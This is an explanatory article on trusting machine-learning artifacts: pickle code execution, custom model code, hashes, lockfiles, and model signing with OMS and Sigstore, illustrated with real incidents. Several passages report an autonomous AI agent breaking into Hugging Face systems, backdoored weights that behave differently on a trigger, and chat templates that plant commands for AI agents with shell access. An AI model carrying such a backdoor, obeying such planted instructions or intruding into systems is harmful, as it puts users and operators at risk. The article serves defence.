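# Deciding whether to trust machine-learning files and packages: signatures, provenance and blocklists

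## Background: what is downloaded, how it can do harm, and what hashes and signatures are

People who build machine-learning systems write only a small part of what they run. They also install packages that strangers published and download models that strangers trained. Each of these is an *artifact*, a file or set of files that someone distributes and someone else loads or installs. Artifacts come from *registries*, such as PyPI for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages, and Hugging Face for models. A model registry is also called a *hub*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that security researchers at malspark counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. Anyone with an account can add a repository.

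Some of these artifacts are malicious. Loading one may run an attacker's program on the user's machine or install a model with hidden behaviour. Three kinds of evidence help a user decide whether to accept an artifact. A signature shows who released its exact bytes, provenance describes how it was made, and a blocklist lists artifacts that somebody has already judged malicious. How useful each one is depends on where the problem was introduced, so it helps to follow one ordinary case from start to finish.

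### From the author to the user's machine

A small team wants to add a language model to its product. An engineer types a command to install a Python library for running models, and the installer downloads the library from PyPI along with a few dozen packages it depends on. The engineer then writes a line of Python that names a model on Hugging Face. The library downloads the model's configuration, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model reads) and several gigabytes of *weights*, the numbers that training produced. It then builds the model in memory from these files. The whole process takes a few minutes, and nobody on the team has read any of the downloaded packages or model files.

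A dishonest author can put anything in those files. In May 2026 an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), its makers had copied the original's description nearly word for word and added a Python file that downloaded data-stealing malware onto Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face took it down.

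An attacker who gets an honest author's password or access token can also publish harmful files under that author's name. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, a study of five model hubs, that users more readily switch off safeguards for a source they trust. That presumably makes a hijacked account more useful to an attacker than a new one.

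A package often passes through a build system, a server that turns the author's source code into the finished package, before it reaches the registry. Whoever controls that server can ship a package that does not match its source, and reading the source will not reveal the tampering. Intruders did this to the software company SolarWinds in an attack discovered in 2020. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists that attack among the incidents that prompted the push for tamper-resistant build services. For a model, the nearest equivalent of the build is the training run and any conversions that follow. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain of open models, lists training on poisoned data and training with a vulnerable version of a framework among the risks.

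The registry stores the files and controls which bytes users receive under each name. Intruders who took it over could swap a file for every user or for just one. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent did break into part of Hugging Face's production systems, starting from a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

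Many companies download from a mirror, a server that keeps copies, rather than directly from the registry. Model libraries also keep a copy in a cache on the local disk. Siddiq and colleagues include both among the possible targets of attack. An altered copy in a mirror or cache reaches the user even though the original on the hub is unchanged, and the attacker's code can keep running from a poisoned cache without a network connection.

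Finally, the engineer might mistype a name and get an impostor's package, or turn off a safeguard by following a tutorial's instructions. If an attacker already controls the team's machine, checking downloads is of little use, because the attacker can change the files after the check.

### Code that runs on installing or loading

Packages are the simpler case because everyone expects them to contain code, but people forget how early that code can run. An npm package can specify a script that the installer runs as soon as the files arrive, before any program has used the package. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes one such package, js-logger-pack, whose hidden script downloaded malware for the victim's operating system. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found that newer versions of the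 package sent stolen data to private datasets on Hugging Face. Python packages distributed as source code can also run code during installation, and any Python package can run code when a program imports it.

Model files can also contain code, which is more surprising because a model sounds like a very long list of numbers. Some file formats do store only numbers, but *pickle*, Python's built-in way of saving objects, can store more than that. PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework, saves weights in pickle by default, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading such a file can run arbitrary code.

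Loading a pickle file can do harm because the file is a small program. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *DITTO*. The file holds a sequence of instructions, which Python carries out one after another, keeping intermediate results in a pile called a stack. One instruction imports a Python function by name, others put its arguments on the stack, and another takes the function and arguments off the stack and calls the function. In a harmless file, the function might rebuild an array of weights. But the file can name almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Loading the file then runs the command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example of a command, placed at the front of a model file, that would delete everything on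 the user's disk.

Pickle remains common. Downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Those figures probably overstate the exposure, because some repositories also hold a safer copy of the model and a download count does not show which copy the user loaded. *PickleBall* (2025) puts monthly downloads of repositories that hold both kinds of copy at 1.70 billion. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The 929 included repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

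One partial remedy is a restricted loader, such as the one in PyTorch, which reads pickle files but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. However, some harmless models need functions outside the list. Qin and colleagues note that the loader introduced in *PickleBall* failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. Users who hit such an error have a good reason to go back to the unrestricted loader.

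A model can include code in separate Python files as well as in a pickle. Its author may ship these files next to the weights when a new kind of model needs a component that the standard libraries lack. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs them only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The code then runs with the same privileges as the user's own program. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions of this option and its PyTorch counterpart, and found many users who believed that the option only let the library read metadata.

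Attackers use this route. On November 24, 2026, a new account published a model presented as a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog, explains that the configuration file pointed the loader to a credential stealer that would run before the loader read any weights. Hugging Face disabled the attacker's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

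Leaving the option off has not always stopped custom code from running. Researchers at Zafran Labs found three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code in one step and fetched the files in another, so code that the first step missed could run even though the user had not allowed it. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed the flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026).

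How often does a model come with code of its own? Siddiq and colleagues counted across five hubs:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Custom code is the exception on the three large hubs, but there are still about 46,000 instances of it. This count is based mostly on tags and file names, and much of the code in these repositories never runs on loading. The researchers found that loading could reach 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files. The percentages exclude pickle files.

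The percentages in the table show how often a user has to decide whether to run a stranger's code, not how often that code is malicious. The researchers also searched the code for known malware patterns and found matches in 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 83% of those matches were only to the signature of a 3D graphics format. The hubs gave users limited help in deciding whether to run custom code. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning of uploads, and none of them isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

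### Harm without code

*Safetensors* is a file format that avoids the pickle problem by storing only data. Each file opens with a header that lists each array of weights with its shape and position, and everything after the header is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. Hugging Face created it for this reason, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A bug in the software that reads the files could still create a vulnerability. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the library, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* presents the results as grounds for adopting it widely. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also holds data rather than instructions for Python.

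Safetensors makes only the weights file safe to load, so a user who insists on it still has to refuse custom code elsewhere in the repository. It also doesn't prevent the weights from encoding harmful behavior. The weights determine how a model behaves, and whoever trains it can teach it to act normally on nearly all inputs but differently when a certain word or pattern appears. This is called a *backdoor*. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a particular company. Siddiq and colleagues trace the idea to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper, and cite later work in which backdoors survived both further training and compression of the model. A model with a backdoor can be stored in a valid safetensors file, which runs no code when loaded and contains no suspicious function name for a scanner to find.

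The text that surrounds a model can also make it misbehave. Most chat models come with a template, a short script that wraps each user message before the model receives it. When malspark scanned Hugging Face in November 2026, it found five GGUF models with malicious templates. Two of the templates contained instructions to begin every answer with a command that would unpack malware hidden at the end of the model file if the user pasted it into a terminal. The other three targeted AI agents with permission to run commands, and contained instructions to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup reports that people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27. Five out of 3.27 million is a tiny number, but the published scanner examines templates and leftover data at the end of files, where a backdoor in the weights would not show up.

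### Hashes and signatures

Several of these attacks work by giving the user different bytes from the ones the author released. A *cryptographic hash function* lets the user check for this without comparing the whole files. It takes a file of any size and computes a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and even a slight change gives a completely different one. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody has found a practical way to produce such a pair for SHA-256.

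A digest does not show who released the file. *Signatures* can show this, using a pair of matching keys. The author keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to sign. Everyone else can use the *public key* to check a signature but not to make one.

In a toy example of hashing and signing, a model file consists of the numbers 4, 1, 7, 2. The hash function multiplies each number by its position, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 4 + 2 + 21 + 8 = 35, so the digest is 2. The author's private key is 7, and the public key is 3. To sign the file, the author raises the digest to the power of the private key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 2⁷ = 128, the remainder is 29. The author publishes this number next to the file as its signature.

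A user who downloads the file first computes its digest and gets 2. The user then raises the signature, 29, to the power of the public key, 3, and gets 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The two results match, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the third number from 7 to 8 in transit, the digest would have been 5 while the signature still gave 2, so the check would have failed.

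The numbers here are so small that an attacker could try every possible signature for the altered file and soon find that 14 works. Real keys are far too large for that. The toy hash is a worse weakness, because the file 2, 2, 7, 2 also has the digest 2, so the author's signature is valid for a file that the author never saw. Real signing systems depend on the hash in the same way. Sigstore, a system for signing software, computes a digest of the content and then signs the digest, as *Sentry* (2025) describes.

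A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain private key signed a certain digest. The user still has to find out whose key it is, and a dishonest author can put a valid signature on malware.

Few developers seem to check even this much. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, and in the recurring patterns of code around those names they saw no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. A team that wants to do better has four questions to answer before it loads an artifact: whether its bytes are the intended ones, who released it, how it was made, and whether anyone has found it malicious.

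## Digests: identifying exact bytes

A user who already knows the digest of the intended file can check a download by hashing it and comparing the two digests. If they differ, the bytes have changed, and if they match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool that makes this comparison before a Python program loads a model.

A matching digest does not show who made the file or whether it is safe. Dhekne points out that an attacker who can replace both a file and the digest stored beside it can make the two match. The digest therefore has to reach the user by a route the attacker does not control.

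### Why MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer good enough

The check also fails if an attacker can find a different file with the same digest. A hash function has *second-preimage resistance* if nobody can feasibly find another file with the same digest as an existing one. It has *collision resistance* if nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

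Finding a collision takes much less work than matching a given file, because each new file the attacker tries can match any of the earlier ones. For an ideal hash function with an n-bit digest, finding a collision takes roughly 2^(n/2) attempts and matching a given file takes roughly 2^n. For SHA-256 these numbers are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) and 2^256, both far more attempts than anyone could make.

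Collision resistance matters for downloaded artifacts because the author may be the attacker. A dishonest author who can produce collisions could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest. If a company reviewed the harmless model and recorded its digest, its checks would later accept the harmful one.

This kind of trick works against MD5, an older hash function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce one in seconds. The makers of Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that made Flame look like Microsoft software. SHA-1 collisions took longer to find, but in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, after about 2^63 computations.

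Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on MD5 or SHA-1, so even an MD5 digest makes it hard for an outsider to replace an honest author's file. But a user who is still deciding whether to trust an author can't assume the author is honest, and should use SHA-256 or another function without known collisions.

### Changing one byte

Suppose that a tiny model file contains five weights, each stored as one byte. Someone changes the first weight from 104 to 72, which flips a single bit. The digest changes completely:

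| Bytes in the file | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| 104, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| 72, 101, 108, 108, 111 | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The bytes spell "hello" and "Hello" when read as text, so anyone can reproduce the digests with a standard tool. The two digests match in only three of their 64 character positions, about as many as chance would produce.

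Because of this sensitivity, a user with a *pin*, a record of the digest they expect, can detect any tampering with a file, however slight. But it also makes a blocklist of digests easy to evade. An attacker whose malicious model is on the list can change the last bit of one weight among billions. The model will behave almost exactly as before, but its new digest won't be on the list.

### Pins, lockfiles and names

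Pins for packages are usually stored in a *lockfile*, which a package manager writes when it works out which packages a project needs, including their dependencies. The lockfile records each package's exact version and, in many tools, its digest. Later installations fetch the same versions, and the package manager can use the digests to check that the bytes are the same too. Help Net Security's *ENISA advisory examines package manager security risks* (2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, includes lockfiles and hash verification among the practices in its March 2026 advisory.

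A list of version numbers does not identify exact bytes. In its report on attacks on the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages, PyPI (2026) warns that anyone who installs without a lock file may receive new code each time. It suggests `uv lock`, `pipenv`, or `pip-compile` with the option that generates hashes. It also warns that `pip freeze`, which many Python developers use to record their packages, does not create a lock file. That command normally records names and versions without digests.

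A pin can protect a download even when an attacker controls the connection. The company eMudhra issues certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In October 2026 it emerged that eMudhra had generated eight of its keys so badly that anyone could recover them (Nesbitt, *This Week in Package Management*, 2026). An attacker could use such a key to impersonate PyPI to any program that trusted eMudhra's certificates. *How the Python ecosystem responded to the eMudhra intermediate compromise* (Python Software Foundation, 2026) explains that browsers quickly blocked the certificates, but tools such as pip had no comparable way to block them without a software update.

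Users therefore needed a new version of pip, which they would usually download with the old, vulnerable one. *Information for Python users regarding eMudhra / emSign CA certificate security incident* (Larson, 2026) included a command with the new version's address and SHA-256 digest, which began with fd7f4dfa. Users could confirm the digest in an up-to-date browser. The old pip would then reject any file with a different digest, including one sent by an impostor.

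Names, tags and branches are easier to type than digests, but somebody can make each of them point to different bytes. A program that loads a Hugging Face model by name gets the current contents of the repository's main branch unless the programmer specifies a revision. The repository's owner can still move a revision that is a branch or a tag. A full commit identifier is safer because Git, the version-control system that the hub uses, computes it by hashing the repository's contents and history, traditionally with SHA-1. The identifier protects the user against a dishonest server only if the user's software hashes the files that arrive.

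In March 2025, attackers redirected the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files to a commit that leaked passwords and keys into build logs. More than 23,000 GitHub repositories used this component in their automated builds. Those that referred to it by an earlier commit identifier did not receive the new code.

A name can even pass to a new owner. Nesbitt describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in npm, which used a source repository's name, rather than its permanent number, to check whether it was allowed to publish a package. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Some tools let users require more than a name. Nesbitt notes that the tool installer mise has a "paranoid" mode in which anyone who imports a shared configuration must specify a full commit hash or a digest.

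### One digest for a model of many files

A large model is usually a collection of files, and the weights alone may fill dozens of them. To identify the whole collection with one digest, the publisher hashes each file, lists the file names and digests in a *manifest*, and hashes the manifest to produce a *root digest*. If one byte changes in any file, that file's digest changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the root digest. The publisher can also sign the manifest instead of every file.

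Two people with the same files must produce identical manifests, or their root digests will differ. The scheme therefore has to fix a *canonical order*, such as alphabetical by file path, and an exact format for each line. The manifest must also include the file names, because otherwise an attacker could swap the contents of two files that the program treats differently. A careful checker also looks for files that the manifest doesn't list, since checking only the listed ones would miss a Python file that somebody had added to the folder.

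The same idea works inside a single large file. To build a *Merkle tree*, the publisher divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one root digest remains. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default size in *Sentry*, a 100-gigabyte model has about 12 million blocks and a tree about 24 levels high. If one block changes, the publisher can update the root by rehashing that block and recomputing the roughly 24 digests above it, provided the other digests are still available.

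### The cost of hashing large models

A hash function has to read every byte, so hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size. Dhekne measured a median of 0.032 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file and 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte, or about 310 mebibytes a second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes and a one-terabyte model about 50 minutes.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, similarly estimate that hashing on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes and more than tens of minutes for models approaching a terabyte. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 gigabytes each. That works out to about a minute per 100 gigabytes, so it assumes faster hashing than the other estimates. Hashing time depends a good deal on the machine and the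 hash function.

Even a five-minute check is tolerable for a single download, because fetching 100 gigabytes at one gigabit per second already takes more than 13 minutes. The delay matters more to a company that wants to check a model every time it loads, for instance because an insider might have altered the stored copy.

GPUs can shorten the delay by using a Merkle tree, which lets their thousands of processing units hash many blocks of a file at once. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a single file in sequence, combining each block with the result from the previous one, so most of those units would be idle.

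*Sentry* describes a tool that builds such trees on the GPU. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters, 8.6 gigabytes), took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. The fastest version of the tool, which hashes the weights in place in GPU memory, was 11 to 269 times as fast on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU as hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX CPU.

The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, at most 30 times on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have instructions that accelerate SHA-256. On an A100, a GPU built for data centres, the speedup with SHA-256 reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. Hashing the weights in place needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory, whereas first copying them into one continuous block needed as much extra memory as the model itself.

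Training data poses another problem because training programs shuffle it. For datasets, *Sentry* uses a *lattice hash*, which hashes each item separately and adds the digests. The order doesn't affect the sum, so the tool can keep a running total as shuffled data arrives. When the researchers applied the same method to models, where order does matter, they mixed each block's position into its digest to prevent an attacker from rearranging the blocks.

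Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system based on Intel GPUs and say that it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. The system hashes a model too big for GPU memory in chunks and uses a Merkle tree to combine the chunks' digests into one root. They put the capacity of a current connection between main memory and a GPU at 32 gigabytes a second, so moving 100 gigabytes would take at least three seconds, however fast the GPU hashes them. They say that hashing on the GPU also reduces the opportunity for tampering. If a CPU checks a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory can alter it after the check.

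Neither system removes the need to check files on disk. A Merkle root differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the method and the block size. A digest of the weights in GPU memory doesn't cover the chat template or any Python code in the repository. For a pickle file, a check at that stage comes too late, because loading the weights may already have run an attacker's command. Dhekne's tool avoids this by checking the file before Python unpacks it.

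### Which package managers check digests

Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether 25 package managers would notice if a registry sent them altered packages (*Package managers have an integrity problem*, October 2026). Ryan set up each package manager in a small Linux container with a sample project and tried it with and without a lockfile. The container's network traffic passed through a program that simulated a compromised registry by inserting malicious code into popular packages. The attack succeeded if the sample project ran that code.

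Ryan assumed that the attacker controlled every server that users connect to, but not the private signing keys stored behind those servers. The container trusted the fake registry's certificate, so an encrypted connection gave no protection. Ryan used the latest versions with their default settings, and then looked for extra steps that would make the check work. The results for digests were as follows:

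| Result | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Checked every package, even without a lockfile | Go, vcpkg |
| Checked if the project had a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Checked with a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, NuGet, pip, Pub |
| Did not check with a lockfile, or the test did not apply | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

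Python machine-learning projects mostly depend on four of these tools. uv and Poetry check digests automatically as long as the team keeps a lockfile, but pip and Conda require an extra step. Many people who follow a model's installation instructions skip that step because they type only `pip install` and a package name. Even an option that requires digests may have gaps. According to Nesbitt, uv did not enforce that requirement when it appeared in a constraints file, a secondary list of permitted versions, until version 0.13.0, released in October 2026.

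The lockfile matters so much because a compromised registry can send a false digest along with a false package, but an intruder there can't change a digest that the project recorded before the break-in. Go and vcpkg don't need a lockfile for this because they have another source of digests. Go's own package manager checks a signed public log of digests, and vcpkg, a package manager for C and C++, keeps them in its build recipes.

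Programming communities differ widely in how often they share lockfiles. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared seven package managers in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*. According to the summary by Nesbitt (2025) in *Package management papers*, nearly all Go projects stored a lockfile with their source code, while almost no Gradle projects did. A lockfile kept only on one developer's laptop doesn't help a colleague who installs the project elsewhere.

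Ryan also tested whether the tools checked signatures, which could spare users from obtaining a digest for every package. Only Go did so by default. Bundler, Gem, Gradle, Maven, npm and NuGet could do so if configured. Nine others, including pip, uv and Poetry, had missing or incomplete code for the check. The remaining nine, including Conda and vcpkg, had no signatures to verify. According to Nesbitt, Ryan proposes that lockfiles record who signed each package as well as its digest.

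These results concern a compromised registry, which causes trouble less often than a compromised developer. Ryan expects that to change if developers' accounts become harder to steal. The test also covered only one configuration of each tool, so a team that uses pip with a full list of digests is better protected than the table suggests.

### When the first download was already bad

A lockfile records the digest of whatever the package manager fetched first. If that was malware, later checks will still pass as long as the bytes haven't changed. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) argues that lockfiles therefore don't replace signatures, because a locked digest can't show whether the bytes were ever the right ones. Dhekne acknowledges the same limit for *Modelstamp*, which will pass a model that was malicious from the start.

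The objection is correct, but a pin still reduces how often something can go wrong. A team that installs its packages 50 times a day without a pin could receive something new each time. If it pins them, it takes that risk only when it creates or updates the pin, and can check carefully then. It can scan the files, wait a few days for others to find problems, or compare the digest with the one a colleague received on another network. That comparison would expose a registry that was sending altered files to selected users, but not an author who sent the same malware to everyone. If someone later finds malware in a release, the team can also use the recorded digests to find which projects used it.

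Pins hold back repairs as well as attacks, as the eMudhra incident also showed. Many Python programs get their list of trusted certificate issuers from a package called certifi, and a project with an old version of certifi in its lockfile would keep installing the old list. Nesbitt reports that the Gentoo developer Michał Górny therefore told users to update certifi in every lockfile. Each update replaced a familiar digest with a new one, which by itself gave no reason to trust the new file.

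## Signatures: who released these bytes

A pin lets a user reject every file except the one whose digest they recorded. A new version has a new digest, so the pin can't help the user decide whether to accept it. A signature can help, because a user who knows which key or account the author signs with can check that the same author signed the new version, no matter where the file came from.

Files often pass through servers that their author doesn't control. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that signatures are useful even when a registry is well defended, because the registry's protections don't automatically extend to copies on a mirror, a company's proxy or a machine without an internet connection. In August 2026 attackers gained administrator access to a package server at OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source cloud software. OpenInfra noticed on September 15 and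 told everyone who had downloaded anything since August 28 to stop using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (2026). If the packages' authors had signed them before uploading, users could have worked out which ones the attackers had changed.

### Signing a model with OMS

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard for signing all the files of a model together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and other companies. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and `model_signing`, a free tool that implements it.

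Suppose the five-weight model from the previous section sits in a folder with a chat template that consists of the word "test". The tool first hashes each file. It gets a digest beginning 2cf24dba for the weights and one beginning 9f86d081 for the template.

Next it writes the file names and digests into a manifest. OMS uses the *in-toto statement*, a general format for statements about software. Its *subject* identifies what the statement is about, and its *predicate* contains what the signer asserts about it. Here the subject is the model, with a root digest, and the predicate contains the list of files.

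*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, gives two reasons not to sign each file separately. Users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different releases could be mixed. For example, somebody could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature on the manifest covers the files as a set.

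The tool then wraps the statement in a *Dead Simple Signing Envelope* (DSSE) and signs it with the private key. The signature covers the exact bytes of the statement and a label for its type. The label prevents an attacker from passing off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another.

Finally, the tool saves the envelope in a *Sigstore bundle*, a file that also holds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The signature is *detached*, meaning it is stored alongside the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. Putting the signature inside the model would have required adapting every model format, and CoSAI notes that the number of formats keeps growing.

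CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. But NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs its models just before publishing them, so those signatures can't reveal changes made before signing.

### Checking the signature

The user's copy of the tool begins with the bundle. It checks the signature on the envelope and whether the signer is the one the user expects. If both checks succeed, it reads the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results. For the toy model, the outcomes would be as follows:

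| Files in the folder | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights (2cf24dba…) and template (9f86d081…) | Accept |
| Weights (185f8db3…) and template (9f86d081…) | Reject, because the weights have changed |
| Weights (2cf24dba…) only | Reject, because the template is missing |
| Weights (2cf24dba…), template (9f86d081…) and a Python file | Reject, because the manifest doesn't list the Python file |

The signature on the manifest is valid in all four cases, so a program that checks only the signature will miss the problem. It can find the problem only by comparing the manifest with the actual files.

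CoSAI allows partial checks. A hub may offer the same model in safetensors and pickle, and someone who wants only the safetensors version can save time by hashing only those files. This is safe as long as the program that loads the model can't read any unchecked files.

CoSAI advises checking a file's signature straight after the download and, ideally, again just before loading, since somebody may have altered the copy on disk in the meantime. Google (2025) adds that a team should also check a model before training it further. NVIDIA recommends using pip's digest check when installing the checking tool, because a tampered version could approve anything.

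### Keys, certificates and logins

So far the check shows only that whoever holds a certain private key signed the manifest. OMS supports several ways of connecting that key to a person or company, and the choice affects whom the user has to trust.

The simplest way to sign a release is with a key pair that the publisher creates once and uses for years. The user trusts that their copy of the public key is genuine and that the publisher has kept the private key secret. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the publisher's name until users stop trusting the key.

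Keys can also leak by accident. In August 2026 Mozilla replaced a key that it used to sign some Firefox and Thunderbird files, because an unencrypted copy had ended up in a private GitHub repository. The Space Lab's *Mozilla Rotates Firefox and Thunderbird GPG Key After Private GitHub Exposure* (2026) reports no evidence of misuse, but users of some Linux distributions may have had to remove the old key by hand. A publisher can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request and never reveals it. An intruder on the publisher's computer might still get the device to sign something, but couldn't copy the key. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the OMS tool, lists support for such devices.

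A company with many teams may prefer *certificates*. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, and the organisation that signs it is a *certificate authority*. The user stores the authority's own certificate, the *root*, and accepts any signing key the authority has certified. The company can then replace a signing key without contacting every user.

In return, the user has to trust the authority, and a thief who steals the authority's key can create a certificate for any name it covers. The eMudhra incident came close to this. Help Net Security reported in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) that two of the company's eight recoverable keys were for signing code. Each private key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long, but all of them were below 256, and one was 4. eMudhra said it had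 not used the keys to issue certificates to customers, but anyone who recovered a code-signing key could have issued certificates with it. An OMS user can avoid relying on public authorities like eMudhra by accepting only the root of the publisher's own company.

Sigstore instead ties each signature to a login. It calls this *keyless signing*, although the signer still needs a key for a few minutes. The signer's computer creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token, a short signed message that confirms the signer's identity. An automated training job can also get a token, with the job itself as the identity. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about 10 minutes, that ties the new public key to that identity. The computer signs the model, and the signature and certificate go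 into a *transparency log*, a public record that Sigstore can add entries to but can't quietly remove them from. The computer then discards the private key.

A user who checks the signature a year later will find that the certificate has expired. The expiry doesn't matter if the signing took place within the certificate's 10-minute validity period, which the log entry or a separate timestamp can show.

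Under this system, an old private key is of little use to a thief, but anyone who takes over the signer's account or steals a fresh token can get a certificate in the signer's name. So the user has to trust the login provider, the signer's account security, and Sigstore's certificate authority and log. The log makes a rogue insider's signature visible but doesn't block it, which helps only if somebody at the company watches for unexpected entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* is therefore a bit optimistic in presenting the log as a way to stop such an insider from releasing models under the company's name.

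In November 2026 the security firm Chainguard discovered that one stolen token could be enough to sign files indefinitely. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* traces the flaw to the way that Sigstore's software handled Ed25519, a common type of signing key. An Ed25519 signature has two parts, R and S, and the verifier checks that

S × B = R + h × A

where B is a fixed public value, A is the public key, and h is a hash that depends on the message. (B, R and A are points on a curve rather than ordinary numbers, but the curve has a point that behaves like zero.) Sigstore's software should have rejected zero as a public key, and it didn't. When A is zero, h × A is zero for every message, so the message no longer affects the result. Setting both R and S to zero then gives a signature that is valid for any file at all.

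An attacker could use the stolen token to get a certificate for this worthless key and have a timestamp service date the signature within the 10 minutes. Because the timestamp covered the signature rather than the file, the attacker could attach the same signature and timestamp to new files for years. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on November 22, the day Chainguard reported the flaw.

### Requiring the expected signer

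Anyone can make a key pair, and anyone with a suitable online account can use Sigstore, so a stranger who uploads a malicious model can sign it correctly. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could have signed it under their own names. It would then have passed a check for any valid signature, but not a check for OpenAI's signature.

conda's *CEP 0027*, a standard for signing packages in the Conda package manager, illustrates the stronger rule with Alice, who maintains a package called widgets, and Bob, who uses it. Once Bob trusts Alice's public key, he can reject any statement about widgets that she did not sign with it. The rule connects one signer to one package. If Bob instead kept a list of trusted people and let any of them sign any package, a thief with Alice's key could replace everything he uses.

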